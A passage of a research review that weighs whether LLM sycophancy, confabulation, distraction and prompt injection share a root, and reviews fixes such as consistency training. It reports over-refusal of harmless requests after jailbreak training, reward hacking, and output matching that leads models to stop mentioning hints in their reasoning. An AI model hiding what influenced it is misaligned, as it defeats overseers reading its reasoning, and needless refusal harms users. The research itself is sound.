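Raising the factor generally made the models more compliant on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If those figures are percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 added roughly 7 to 9 points. In Gemma-3-4B, however, sycophancy rose at first and then fell as the neurons became more active.

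If the result holds up, it is the most direct evidence that several failures share parts, because the researchers chose the neurons using only trivia errors, and scaling them also affected other failures. But the controls are much weaker than in the pruning experiment. The researchers report a comparison with random neurons only for predicting wrong answers, not for the scaling. Tripling the activity of any similar group of neurons might have made the models less reliable, and a less reliable model would give up more correct answers and overlook more false premises even if it had no tendency to comply.

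The check on general ability was also narrow. When choosing how many neurons to include, the researchers favoured settings that preserved trivia accuracy with the neurons switched off. That partly guards against damage from suppression, but not against damage from tripling.

Two of the tests are also poorly suited to checking the common-root claim. One used harmful requests from the user, so it doesn't show whether the neurons affect obedience to commands planted in documents. The other asked the model to answer from misleading passages and counted every answer that followed the passage as compliant. Someone who wanted an accurate account of the document would have counted the same answer as a success. If the neurons do control whether a model follows a passage, suppressing them could make it worse at working with documents.

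### What a second team found

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (September 2026) re-examined the neurons in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The neurons again predicted wrong answers. The researchers measured this by the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. For Gemma, the probability was 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people typed into a search engine.

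The choice of neurons was much less stable. In Gemma, the method picked 22 neurons across the three sets of questions, but none for all three. Resampling the training data gave sets of neurons that only partly overlapped, and a classifier with a different kind of penalty ranked at most a quarter of the same neurons near the top. Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had not picked. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty makes the classifier keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps is largely arbitrary.

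So the H-neurons are better understood as samples from larger groups. Such a group could still affect several failures, so a shared mechanism remains possible. But finding the same neuron in two studies, or failing to, is weak evidence about whether the failures share a cause.

The new interventions had small effects:

| Accuracy | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | MedGemma 4B, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.6% | 48.6% |
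| Selected neurons switched off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Selected neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Switching off neurons associated with wrong answers made the models slightly less accurate. Cavus and colleagues take the statistically significant drops as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. However, their significance test compares the altered model with the original, not with the random control, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 2.4-point drop on trivia. Doubling the neurons also lowered accuracy on both sets, which seems more like mild disruption than control over truthfulness.

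The scoring counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that guessed less and answered "I don't know" more often would have scored lower. The fall in accuracy is therefore not necessarily evidence against over-compliance. Counting refusals and invented answers separately would settle whether it is. The same scoring rule could also have put refusals among the "hallucinated" answers used to select the neurons, a problem Gao and colleagues had avoided.

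Cavus and colleagues' work supports the claim that a few neurons can predict confident errors. They did not repeat the tests of false premises, misleading context, sycophancy or harmful requests, so the more important claim, that the same neurons influence several failures, still depends on the original experiments, which lacked some controls.

### Different routes to giving in

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of sycophancy do not share one mechanism, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. We would expect them to share one if a single mechanism produced all four failures. The researchers chose science questions that the model answered correctly until the user said something like "I believe the answer is (B)", and patched its attention heads one at a time.

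Let Δ be the lead of the original answer's logit over that of the answer the user suggested. The researchers copied a head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured

recovery = (Δ after copying − Δ with the opinion) ÷ (Δ without the opinion − Δ with the opinion)

A value of 0 means that the copied output made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the original lead.

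A head could score well just because it helps produce whatever answer the model gives. To separate such heads from ones that carry the user's opinion, the researchers wrote a third prompt that contained no opinion and swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. Heads that help produce any answer should score well in this comparison too, because the correct letter has changed, while heads that carry an opinion should score well only when the user gives one.

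This separated two groups of heads. From layer 17 onwards, the important heads were largely the same in both comparisons. A second group, several layers earlier, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion, and Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. Copying the outputs of four of them from the opinion-free run reduced sycophancy from 100 per cent to 13.5 per cent on questions chosen because the opinion had changed the answer. Switching off a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the prompt contained a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

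The opinion heads do more than repeat words. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described the answer without using any of its words, for instance by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The overlap was also eight of ten when the questions had no answer options, and when the user named another answer only after the model had replied. None of the ten behaved like the heads that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. The repetition effect that Niu and colleagues found may still add to sycophancy, but it can't explain these heads.

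The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer rather than the answer itself. Copying the output of a later head, one that retrieves the answer, into an unrelated question made the first question's answer much more likely. Copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect, presumably because the new question didn't contain what it pointed to.

When the user objected without naming another answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as before, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two settings fell to 0.27. Several of the heads specific to this objection carried information about the model's original, correct answer, which the researchers conclude these heads suppress. Naming an alternative therefore seems to raise the score of the wrong answer, while a bare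 objection seems to lower the score of the right one. In the inequality between S and F, either change can produce the same mistake.

The pruning results for Llama fit this division. Deleting the 1,000 weights reduced the effect of the user's wrong suggestions by 35 per cent but reduced the effect of doubts about a correct answer by only 11 per cent, even though examples of doubt made up half the selection set. In Qwen, the two effects fell by similar amounts (42 and 39 per cent), so the division may not be general. Chen and colleagues did not study Qwen, and Gemma-2-9B gave in to bare objections too rarely for them to analyse.

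They also traced the opinion heads back to Llama's base model, using a bare assertion of the wrong answer because "I" has no fixed referent in a base model. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same before and after post-training. Post-training left the answer-retrieving heads almost unchanged but more than doubled the average effect of the assistant's ten strongest opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116. This matches Yao and colleagues' finding that post-training often amplifies an existing response to claims. Switching off the opinion heads could also test the link with useful updating. If they handle claims from anyone, this should weaken the effect of a textbook's correction as well as a user's guess.

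Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive instead of by wording. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to act as a warm person who values harmony, a flatterer seeking approval, or an anxious person avoiding conflict, and tested each character in 948 situations involving social pressure. The replies were often hard to tell apart, but from layer 14 onwards a probe identified the character perfectly from the model's internal state.

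That result alone is weak evidence for three mechanisms, because each character came with its own instructions and the model may have represented what those instructions said. A probe still reached 96.7 per cent accuracy when only the situations differed, but differences in their wording could explain that. When the researchers switched off heads, they found that the three modes relied largely on the same ones, which was more overlap than the probes had suggested. Of 96 heads, 26 mattered more for the warm character than for the other two, and none was specific to the flatterer or the conflict-avoider.

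The experiment also shows why researchers should both add and remove a suspected cause. Adding a few directions associated with the flatterer to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the change in behaviour. Removing the equivalent directions from each character's own runs changed the model's output less than 7 per cent as much as wiping out the whole layer would have. Jain and colleagues explain this by redundancy, meaning the model has other ways to produce the behaviour. Removing a direction that can create a failure may therefore do little to prevent it.

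### How much of the claim survives

These experiments give little support to the strongest form of the common-root claim, that one set of parts produces all four failures. The best-controlled result links factual sycophancy with accepting claims from better sources, which is a useful ability rather than one of the four failures. Only the H-neuron experiments connect confabulation with sycophancy, and they lack the controls that would rule out general disruption. None of these interventions measured distraction by irrelevant text or obedience to planted commands. The role probes that predict obedience to planted commands and the circuit that recognises familiar names come from separate work on other models, so they can't supply the missing evidence.

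A stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" can both get a model to give up the same right answer, but Llama handles them with mostly different early heads. This makes a single mechanism for all four failures even less likely, because a passage about Saturn's rings or a question about an invented moon differs from a user's opinion far more than "Are you sure?" does. The routes may meet in later layers, but the late heads that Chen and colleagues found also retrieve correct answers, and parts that the model uses for every answer don't support the claim that these failures share a root.

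The evidence is still consistent with a narrower claim, that some of the same weights make a model respond to an asserted answer whether it comes from a user or a textbook. This explains why Shapira and colleagues found that instructions against sycophancy also reduced deference to good sources. Sycophancy and deference to good sources still seem partly separable, since over half of the selected weights differed and Qwen kept three-quarters of its response to sound corrections.

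This work fits the idea of a common cause in training better than the idea of common parts. Both the opinion heads and the H-neurons have counterparts in base models, so post-training did not create them from nothing. But much of what assistants do also begins in pretraining, and two habits can begin there for different reasons. Interventions on finished models can't determine whether the cause is shared, because they don't vary the training.

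Most of the models in these experiments have between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues included models of up to 70 billion and found that the larger ones responded less to the scaling, possibly because more capable models spread the same behaviour over more parts. Outside researchers can't alter the weights of the leading commercial models, so these findings may not describe the systems most people use.

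The most informative next step would take fairly little work. Researchers could test the pruned Llama and Qwen models, along with the random-deletion controls, on maths problems with an irrelevant clause, web pages with a planted command, and questions about things that do not exist. If distraction, prompt injection and confabulation all became rarer while general ability held steady, the strongest version of the claim would have its first solid support. If only sycophancy fell, a shared mechanism would be much harder to defend, at least for those weights.

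## Fixes meant to work across several failures

If the four failures share a root, fixing one should make the others less common. Researchers test this less often than they apply one method to several failures separately and report that it works on each. That result is useful to developers, but it is weak evidence of a shared root, because a general method can fix unrelated faults.

### Rewriting the prompt before answering

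System 2 Attention, which Weston and Sukhbaatar proposed in 2023, was an early attempt at a shared fix. The model first rewrites the prompt to remove opinions and irrelevant text. It then answers the rewritten prompt in a separate run, without access to the original. One of their maths problems asked how much candy Mary had and mentioned the irrelevant fact that Max had 1,000 more books than she did. LLaMA-2-70B-chat included the books in its calculation and answered 328. After rewriting the problem without them, it correctly answered 25.

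The method helped on all three tasks. On 200 trivia questions that came with a user's opinion, accuracy rose from 62.8 to 80.3 per cent, close to the 82.0 per cent the model achieved without the opinion. On maths problems containing an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, accuracy rose from 51.7 to 61.3 per cent. When users asked for comments on an argument they liked or disliked, the neutrality of the comments rose from 2.23 to 3.82 on a five-point scale.

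These gains don't show that opinions and irrelevant text do harm in the same way. Deleting a harmful sentence helps regardless of why it was harmful, and Weston and Sukhbaatar also used different instructions for the two cases. For trivia, they told the model to leave out the user's opinion, and for maths, to keep only what was relevant. They did not test planted commands, which the model would have to read while rewriting and might obey. The Tavessa question also contains nothing to delete.

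The rewriting also stopped the model from benefiting from correct suggestions. With the original prompts, it was more accurate when a user suggested the right answer than when the user suggested nothing. Showing the model both versions of the prompt did not solve the problem, because overall accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 80.3 to 74.5 per cent. Dubois and colleagues' method of turning assertions into questions had the same limitation. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) still reviews System 2 Attention among the earlier methods for making models robust, but most recent work on shared fixes changes the model instead of the prompt.

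### Training on pairs of prompts

Weston and Sukhbaatar suggested that developers could skip the rewriting by training a model to give the improved answer directly from the original prompt. Consistency training does something very similar, except that researchers start with a clean prompt and add the misleading text themselves:

1. They give the model a clean prompt, such as "Which planet has the shortest day?", and record its answer, "Jupiter".
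2. They add framing to make a wrapped prompt, such as "I think it's Saturn. Which planet has the shortest day?"
3. They train the model to respond to the wrapped prompt as it originally responded to the clean one.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, express the many versions of this method as one quantity for training to reduce:

loss = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

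Here x is the request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, in this case with and without the user's guess. The function f picks out what the researchers want to match, d measures how far apart the two results are, and E is the average over many requests and presentations.

The simplest choice is to match outputs. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, given the wrapped prompt, repeats its answer to the clean prompt. If the user's guess cuts the probability of "Jupiter" from 0.90 to 0.40, the loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. Training that restores the probability to 0.90 reduces the loss to about 0.11.

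Researchers can instead record the model's internal activations at each word of the clean prompt, then train the model to nearly match them at the same word of the wrapped one. Suppose the activations at the word "day" are just two numbers, (1.0, 2.0) in the clean prompt and (1.4, 1.7) in the wrapped one. The squared distance between them is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, and training pushes it towards zero. The clean activations come from a frozen copy of the original model, so training can't reduce the distance by making them worse.

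Irpan, Turner and colleagues introduced activation matching in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) and compared it with output matching, which Chua and colleagues had developed earlier. Matching activations at every word made training unstable, so they matched only the words the two prompts share at the end. In the planet example, the user's guess comes first, so the shared ending is the whole question. If the guess came last, the prompts would have almost no shared ending to match.

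### Results and side effects

Irpan and colleagues trained some copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy and others against jailbreaks. The first two rows below come from the sycophancy training and the other four from the jailbreak training:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before training | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
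| Accuracy on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Grants harmful requests, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Grants harmful requests, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answers harmless requests, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The effect on sycophancy was small, and for activation matching it was within the margin of error. Gemini already rarely followed wrong suggestions, so it had little room to improve. Gemma 3 27B, which had more room, avoided wrong suggestions 67.8 per cent of the time before training and about 80 per cent after either method. Its MMLU score also rose slightly.

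Output matching almost eliminated successful jailbreaks on one test, but the model also began refusing harmless requests that looked dangerous. The two tests of harmless requests are small (86 and 105 prompts), and Irpan and colleagues left out the examples of acceptable requests that developers normally add to prevent such refusals.

Training a model on its own answers seems to help preserve its abilities. When the researchers trained Gemini against sycophancy on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model, its MMLU score fell from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent. But a model's own answers don't always protect its abilities. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used output matching to train the open model gpt-oss-20b against sycophancy, and its scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following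 fell by 15 to 35 percentage points.

Han and colleagues blame the fixed set of recorded answers, which a model can memorise without learning the general habit. In their on-policy version, the model writes a new answer to the wrapped prompt at each step of training. A frozen copy, which sees only the clean prompt, then judges each token of that answer:

penalty = ln(probability from the model in training) − ln(probability from the frozen copy)

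If the model gives "Saturn" a probability of 0.50 when the prompt includes the user's guess and the frozen copy gives it 0.05, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3, and training makes "Saturn" less likely. If the two probabilities for "Jupiter" are 0.40 and 0.90, the penalty is about −0.8, and training makes "Jupiter" more likely.

Across three open models, the on-policy version cut how often they gave the user's wrong answer from 15.4 to 8.1 per cent on average, while ordinary output matching cut it to 11.2 per cent. Accuracy on the plain questions hardly changed, and gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three other tests stayed within about 7 points of the original. The on-policy version also did better than output matching against attackers that adapt to each model, but the paper gives conflicting figures for output matching, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

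Output matching can also hide the influence of framing. The clean answer about Jupiter never mentions the user's guess, so training on it discourages the model from mentioning the guess. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a hint still changed the answer after training, models trained by output matching were much less likely to mention the hint. That would make the error harder to catch for a person reading the model's reasoning.

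Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching, rewards the final choice and leaves the rest of the response free. Suppose that a model picks Saturn in 40 per cent of its answers with the user's guess and 5 per cent without it. The reward for an answer is

reward = −(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40)

where T is 1 if the answer is Saturn and 0 if it is not. Choosing Saturn earns −0.21 and choosing another planet earns 0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every answer earns zero. In the two models they tested, this reduced the effect of other kinds of hint at least as much as output matching did, and the models mostly continued to mention the hints. It needed only 64 training questions, but 128 sampled answers to each version of each question.

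### Useful hints lose influence too

Irpan et al. and Han et al. measured sycophancy only with wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would have scored perfectly. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four kinds of training (output, activation, attention and rate matching) on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using both right and wrong hints. All four made the models follow wrong hints less often when the hints had the same form as in training.

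Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. The researchers took questions that a model got wrong without help and added a hint naming either the right option or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of the questions. After training, they followed both far less often, and the two decreases differed by at most 7 percentage points.

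This follows from how the training works. About 80 per cent of the training hints were wrong, and even when a hint was right, output matching trained the model to repeat its own clean answer. For Gemma, that answer differed from the correct hint on 144 of 239 questions. If a model's clean answer is "Saturn" and the user correctly says "Jupiter", training teaches it to keep answering "Saturn".

Gupta and colleagues tried to prevent this by using Bayes' rule to set the targets. They shifted the model's probabilities for the clean question towards the hinted option, as if the hint had a fixed probability r of being right. With r at 0.8, this mostly weakened the whole effect. In Gemma, correct hints still lost 1.45 times as much influence as wrong ones, compared with 1.26 times for ordinary output matching.

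But equal losses aren't necessarily a mistake. A bare "I believe the answer is B" sounds the same whether B is right or wrong, so a model that gave such guesses too much weight should learn to follow right and wrong guesses less. A fairer test would vary the support for the hint. If training reduced the effect of a stranger's guess but not that of a textbook, the model would have learned something about evidence. Gupta and colleagues did not make that comparison, but Shapira and colleagues found a link between sycophancy and deference to credible sources, which gives reason to expect the textbook to lose influence too.

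The fixes depended heavily on the hint's position, which suggests that the models learned something narrower than a better way of weighing claims. The training hints always came before the question. When the same hints appeared at the very end of the prompt, activation matching and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong ones. Training output matching with hints in several positions made it work at the end of the prompt too, but in Llama this training halved the benefit for hints at the beginning.

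Consistency training seems to weaken the hint's effect without replacing the mechanism behind it. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry hints to the answer. After training, Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt, and this corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the remaining errors caused by hints. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent.

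Some of the benefit may not come from consistency. As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained the models on their own clean answers without any hints. In Gemma, this reduced how often the model followed the hint used in training by two-thirds as much as output matching did. In Llama, it made the model follow hints more often.

### Does training against one failure help with another?

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested transfer directly. They trained copies of Gemma-3-27B against sycophancy, jailbreaks or "frustration" and tested each copy on all three. Frustration here means responses that resemble distress after a user repeatedly rejects the model's work. A further test, called prefill, puts the first words of a compliant answer to a harmful request into the model's reply, and measures how much more often the model then complies.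 Lower numbers are better throughout:

| Training | Sycophancy (ratio to original) | Harmful compliance | Frustration (0 to 10) | Extra compliance from prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Against frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Jailbreak training cut sycophancy by more than half, although the training data contained no examples of sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues suggest that both failures involve a confident, misleading context, and that the model learned to resist it more steadily. But harmful compliance was 0.51 after the training, against 0.49 in the original model. If the model had learned to resist misleading pressure, harmful compliance should have fallen too, since the training targeted it, so a shared root is a poor explanation for the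 fall in sycophancy. The model may simply have benefited from further training on its own answers, as Gemma-2-2B did in Gupta and colleagues' control.

Sycophancy training provides a cleaner test because it removed almost all of the sycophancy. Harmful compliance only fell from 0.49 to 0.47. If a single tendency to follow framing caused both failures, harmful compliance should have fallen further. The training did reduce the effect of prefill, so there may be some narrower connection.

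Training against frustration raised harmful compliance from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is right when a user rejects its work but wrong when a user wants something dangerous. This calls for caution in reading the whole table, because two failures could arise from the same mechanism and still need opposite responses. When a fix for one failure makes another worse, that is therefore stronger evidence against a shared fix than against a shared root.

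The same method can also work on problems that don't share a root. Output matching worked on several unrelated problems, including frustration, prefill and the adoption of a villain's character, when Gautam and colleagues trained separately for each. Researchers can choose any pair of prompts for this method, much as they can use example answers to teach both translation and arithmetic, so its success on each problem doesn't show that the problems have anything in common.

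The table also covers only one model. The method in its sycophancy row matches activity in the MLP layers, while the method in the other two rows matches outputs, so a difference between rows could come from the method instead of the failure. More importantly, sycophancy is the only one of the four failures in the table, since jailbreaks are not planted commands and so don't count as prompt injection. The table therefore can't be used to test the transfer from sycophancy to distraction and prompt injection that the common-root claim predicts.

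Gautam and colleagues found that training attention weights to be the same with and without the user's opinion cut sycophancy to about 2 per cent of its original level, averaged over five models. Earlier interventions changed what attention heads produce, not where they attend, so this result is somewhat better evidence that attention to the opinion contributes to sycophancy. It isn't conclusive, because the training could also change the information that the heads copy.

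### Is inconsistency the common cause?

Pres and colleagues cite the success of these methods in arguing that developers should train models for consistency in general instead of patching each failure. Their framework scores a group of answers together, giving 0 if the answers stand in the right relation to each other and −1 if they don't. For sycophancy, two prompts contain the same request but reveal different preferences, and the answers should mean the same thing. For new facts, the answers should change together. A model that accepts the news that Spain won the World Cup should also stop naming Argentina as the reigning champions.

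Their diagnosis, that training judges each answer alone, may explain why inconsistency persists, but not the direction of the error. A model not trained to be consistent could change its answer in many ways when a user mentions Saturn, so something else must explain why it moves towards Saturn.

The framework also requires someone to decide which differences between prompts should matter. Pres and colleagues expect the objection that this only moves the difficulty elsewhere, and reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is usually easier than writing the right answer. This is plausible for an irrelevant passage, which should leave the answer unchanged, but less so for a user's claim, which should sometimes change it.

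Consistency alone can also reward useless behaviour, since a model that avoids every question never contradicts itself. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports a problem of this kind in training a model to treat matching political requests from opposing sides the same way. Rewarding only an equal tone pushed the model towards hedging and refusal. When only equal helpfulness was rewarded, the model tended to take whatever stance the prompt requested, uncritically. Preventing both problems required combining the two rewards. Pres and colleagues likewise recommend training for consistency alongside ordinary rewards for helpful and specific answers, and they leave open when consistency would make a model too rigid.

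### When the clean answer is already wrong

A more serious objection is that consistency training can make a fault more stable. Africa and Mani tested this on models they had deliberately made faulty. To make a model sycophantic, they trained it on conversations in which it confirmed users' correct answers for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The model then confirmed wrong answers too.

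Consistency training tended to make these models more sycophantic. Activation matching raised sycophancy rates by an average of 18.8 percentage points and lowered them in only 2 of 20 runs. Output matching raised them by an average of 10.0 points but lowered them in 7 of 20 runs, a split that chance could explain. The same methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Activation matching cut it by 55.2 points and output matching by 48.5.

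Africa and Mani suggest that the training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, while attempts at reward hacking varied widely. They attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting point. An ordinary assistant usually answers the clean prompt well, but Africa and Mani's models often showed the fault even in their clean answers. This explanation is incomplete, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor and so contains no claim for the model to agree with.

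The danger seems smaller for finished assistants. In a comparison of Llama models that had been made sycophantic, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points when the starting point was a base model and lowered it by 0.2 points when the starting point was an assistant. Using the method before other safety training would therefore be riskier than using it afterwards.

Confabulation presents the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose a model answers "About 16 hours" when asked how long a day is on Tavessa. Because that is its response to the clean prompt, consistency training would teach it to give the same answer however the user asks. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to judge its own accuracy requires an outside source of truth.

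*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a version of output matching that avoids bad targets. It uses a fact only if the model's answers to several neutrally worded questions agree with each other and match a source text. This check keeps invented answers out of the training data, but it also excludes the questions on which models confabulate. The model produces its target answers under a short instruction to be honest, which the training prompts omit.

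One variation from Han and colleagues, which gives the frozen copy more information than the model in training instead of less, might help with those questions. In one example, the copy was given a warning that toddlers should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the model learned to mention the danger when a parent only asked for a recipe. Researchers could similarly tell the frozen copy that Tavessa doesn't exist and train the model to respond appropriately without being told. This would work only if the model can already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, as Ferrando and colleagues' experiments suggest it often can. If it can't, the training might teach it to deny that real but obscure moons exist.

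## Fixes for single failures and what they cost

Developers more often treat one failure at a time, with a prompt, a change to the model's internal state or extra training. A successful fix makes the model resist input such as a user's guess, an irrelevant passage, a planted command or a false premise, but it may also make the model resist things it should accept, such as a sound correction or a reasonable question.

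Comparing these costs takes two success rates: a, the share of bad framing that the model resists, and b, the share of good input that it accepts. Psychologists combine such rates into one measure of how well somebody tells two kinds of case apart:

separation = z(a) + z(b)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. A model that gets 84 per cent of both kinds of case right has a separation of 2. Suppose a fix makes it more suspicious of everything, so that it resists 98 per cent of bad framing but accepts only 50 per cent of good input. The separation is still 2, because the fix has only shifted the model's threshold for accepting input. The separation rises if the model gets better at telling bad framing from good input.

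### Prompts and steering against sycophancy

The easiest fix to apply is an instruction, and Shapira and colleagues tried two. In the gentle version, they asked the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing. In the firm version, they told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer just because the user pushes back. They also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it runs. They computed this vector as the average difference between the model's states on questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion, then chose the layer, sign and strength that most favoured the right answer on a separate set of questions.

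The table shows how many correct answers the user overturned, and how accurate the models were on two tests in which no user states an opinion (all figures are percentages):

| Fix | Llama-3.1-8B, overturned | Llama, MMLU | Llama, trivia | Qwen2.5-7B, overturned | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 51.3 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| Gentle prompt | 21.8 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 48.3 | 57.7 | 22.4 |
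| Firm prompt | 43.2 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 20.4 |
| Steering | 55.0 | 45.0 | 21.6 | 50.3 | 66.1 | 36.2 |

The gentle prompt worked well against Llama's sycophancy but lowered its score by 21 points on MMLU and 25 on trivia. In Qwen, both prompts did little to reduce sycophancy and cut trivia accuracy by nearly half. Steering barely reduced sycophancy in either model and cut Llama's trivia accuracy by two-thirds.

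Some of this loss may come from the form of the answers rather than from missing knowledge. With the gentle prompt, Llama scored higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro is the harder test. Its MMLU-Pro score was 47.5 per cent, slightly higher than without the prompt. A model that has started adding doubts and caveats might fail a test that expects a bare answer. The prompts also gave little protection against an argument with no content, which still overturned 79 per cent of Llama's correct answers under the gentle prompt and nearly 90 per cent under the firm one.

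As described earlier, these fixes also lowered deference to credible sources. The two effects are strongly correlated, but the correlation doesn't show how large one is relative to the other. It could be just as high whether each 10-point drop in deference to users came with a 1-point or a 10-point drop in deference to textbooks. A low rate of sycophancy can mislead for the same reason. If ignoring a user's unsupported claim counts as correct resistance and following a credible source counts as correct acceptance, Claude Sonnet 5 has a separation of 1.3 and Claude Opus 5, the less sycophantic of the two, has only 0.2.

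In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested whether steering also suppresses agreement that a model should keep. Buchan presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, the user said in one that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste such as tea or coffee, the model agreed with whichever side the user took. The model has no right answer to give up there, so this isn't factual sycophancy. The drawback of steering shows up on the factual topics.

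The steering vector v was the model's average internal state before it disagreed minus its average state before it agreed, and the intervention was

new state = old state + αv

With α at 2, agreement fell by 89 per cent on the seven topics and by 14 per cent on true statements. The model had agreed with both about equally often beforehand.

In those conversations, the prompt asked the model to answer as a friend having a casual chat. When Buchan asked neutrally instead, the model agreed with the user on the sycophantic topics only 5 per cent of the time, so there was almost no sycophancy to fix. Steering at half the strength still cut agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 per cent. If a developer leaves such a vector switched on, this drop affects every conversation, including those where the model had no tendency to flatter. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because Buchan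 used one small model and drew ten answers to each statement.

Llama's internal state represented the two kinds of agreement differently, but the steering vector overlapped about equally with both, so the fix didn't use this difference, which a selective fix would need. Indiscriminate steering can still have uneven effects if some of the model's answers are harder to change than others. For example, steering that reverses a casual preference for tea may leave the answer "The Earth is round" unchanged.

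Persuasion-balanced training rewards a model for keeping a right answer when it meets an argument for a wrong one, and for giving up a wrong answer when it meets an argument for the right one. If the two cases are equally common, a model that always resists earns half the possible reward, as does one that always gives in. Consistency training usually rewards only resistance, which helps explain why it reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones.

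Even a balanced reward teaches the model little if the user only offers guesses without supporting arguments. To learn about evidence, the model needs training arguments that vary in quality as well as in whether their conclusions are true. Shapira and colleagues also expect separating sycophancy from useful updating to require targeted training, and they consider it an unsolved problem.

### Rewarding useful passages

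A model that ignored every added passage would never be distracted, but it would miss the useful ones. Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, therefore trained models on questions that came with a distractor, a helpful hint, both or neither. They used reinforcement learning with one reward for a correct final answer and another for copying or paraphrasing the useful information in a marked part of the reasoning. For the second reward, another model compared that part with the correct passage.

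The extra reward is there because a right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have used the hint, or ignored everything and relied on memory. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or was distracted. The model can earn the reward for finding the passage only by reading its context and choosing from it.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with three others: a prompt for working with large collections of text, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer, and fine-tuning on examples that showed both the answer and the relevant reference. These are the ordinary means of each model's eleven NoisyBench scores with task-like distractors:

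| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 26.8 | 50.3 |
| Prompt | 35.5 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 25.2 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Reward for the answer | 40.8 | 39.7 | 50.8 |
| Reward for the answer and the passage | 42.9 | 42.4 | 52.7 |

Fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier abilities. Rewarding correct answers produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models, and rewarding them for finding the passage added another 2 to 3 points. In the largest model, the two rewards together added only 2.4 points.

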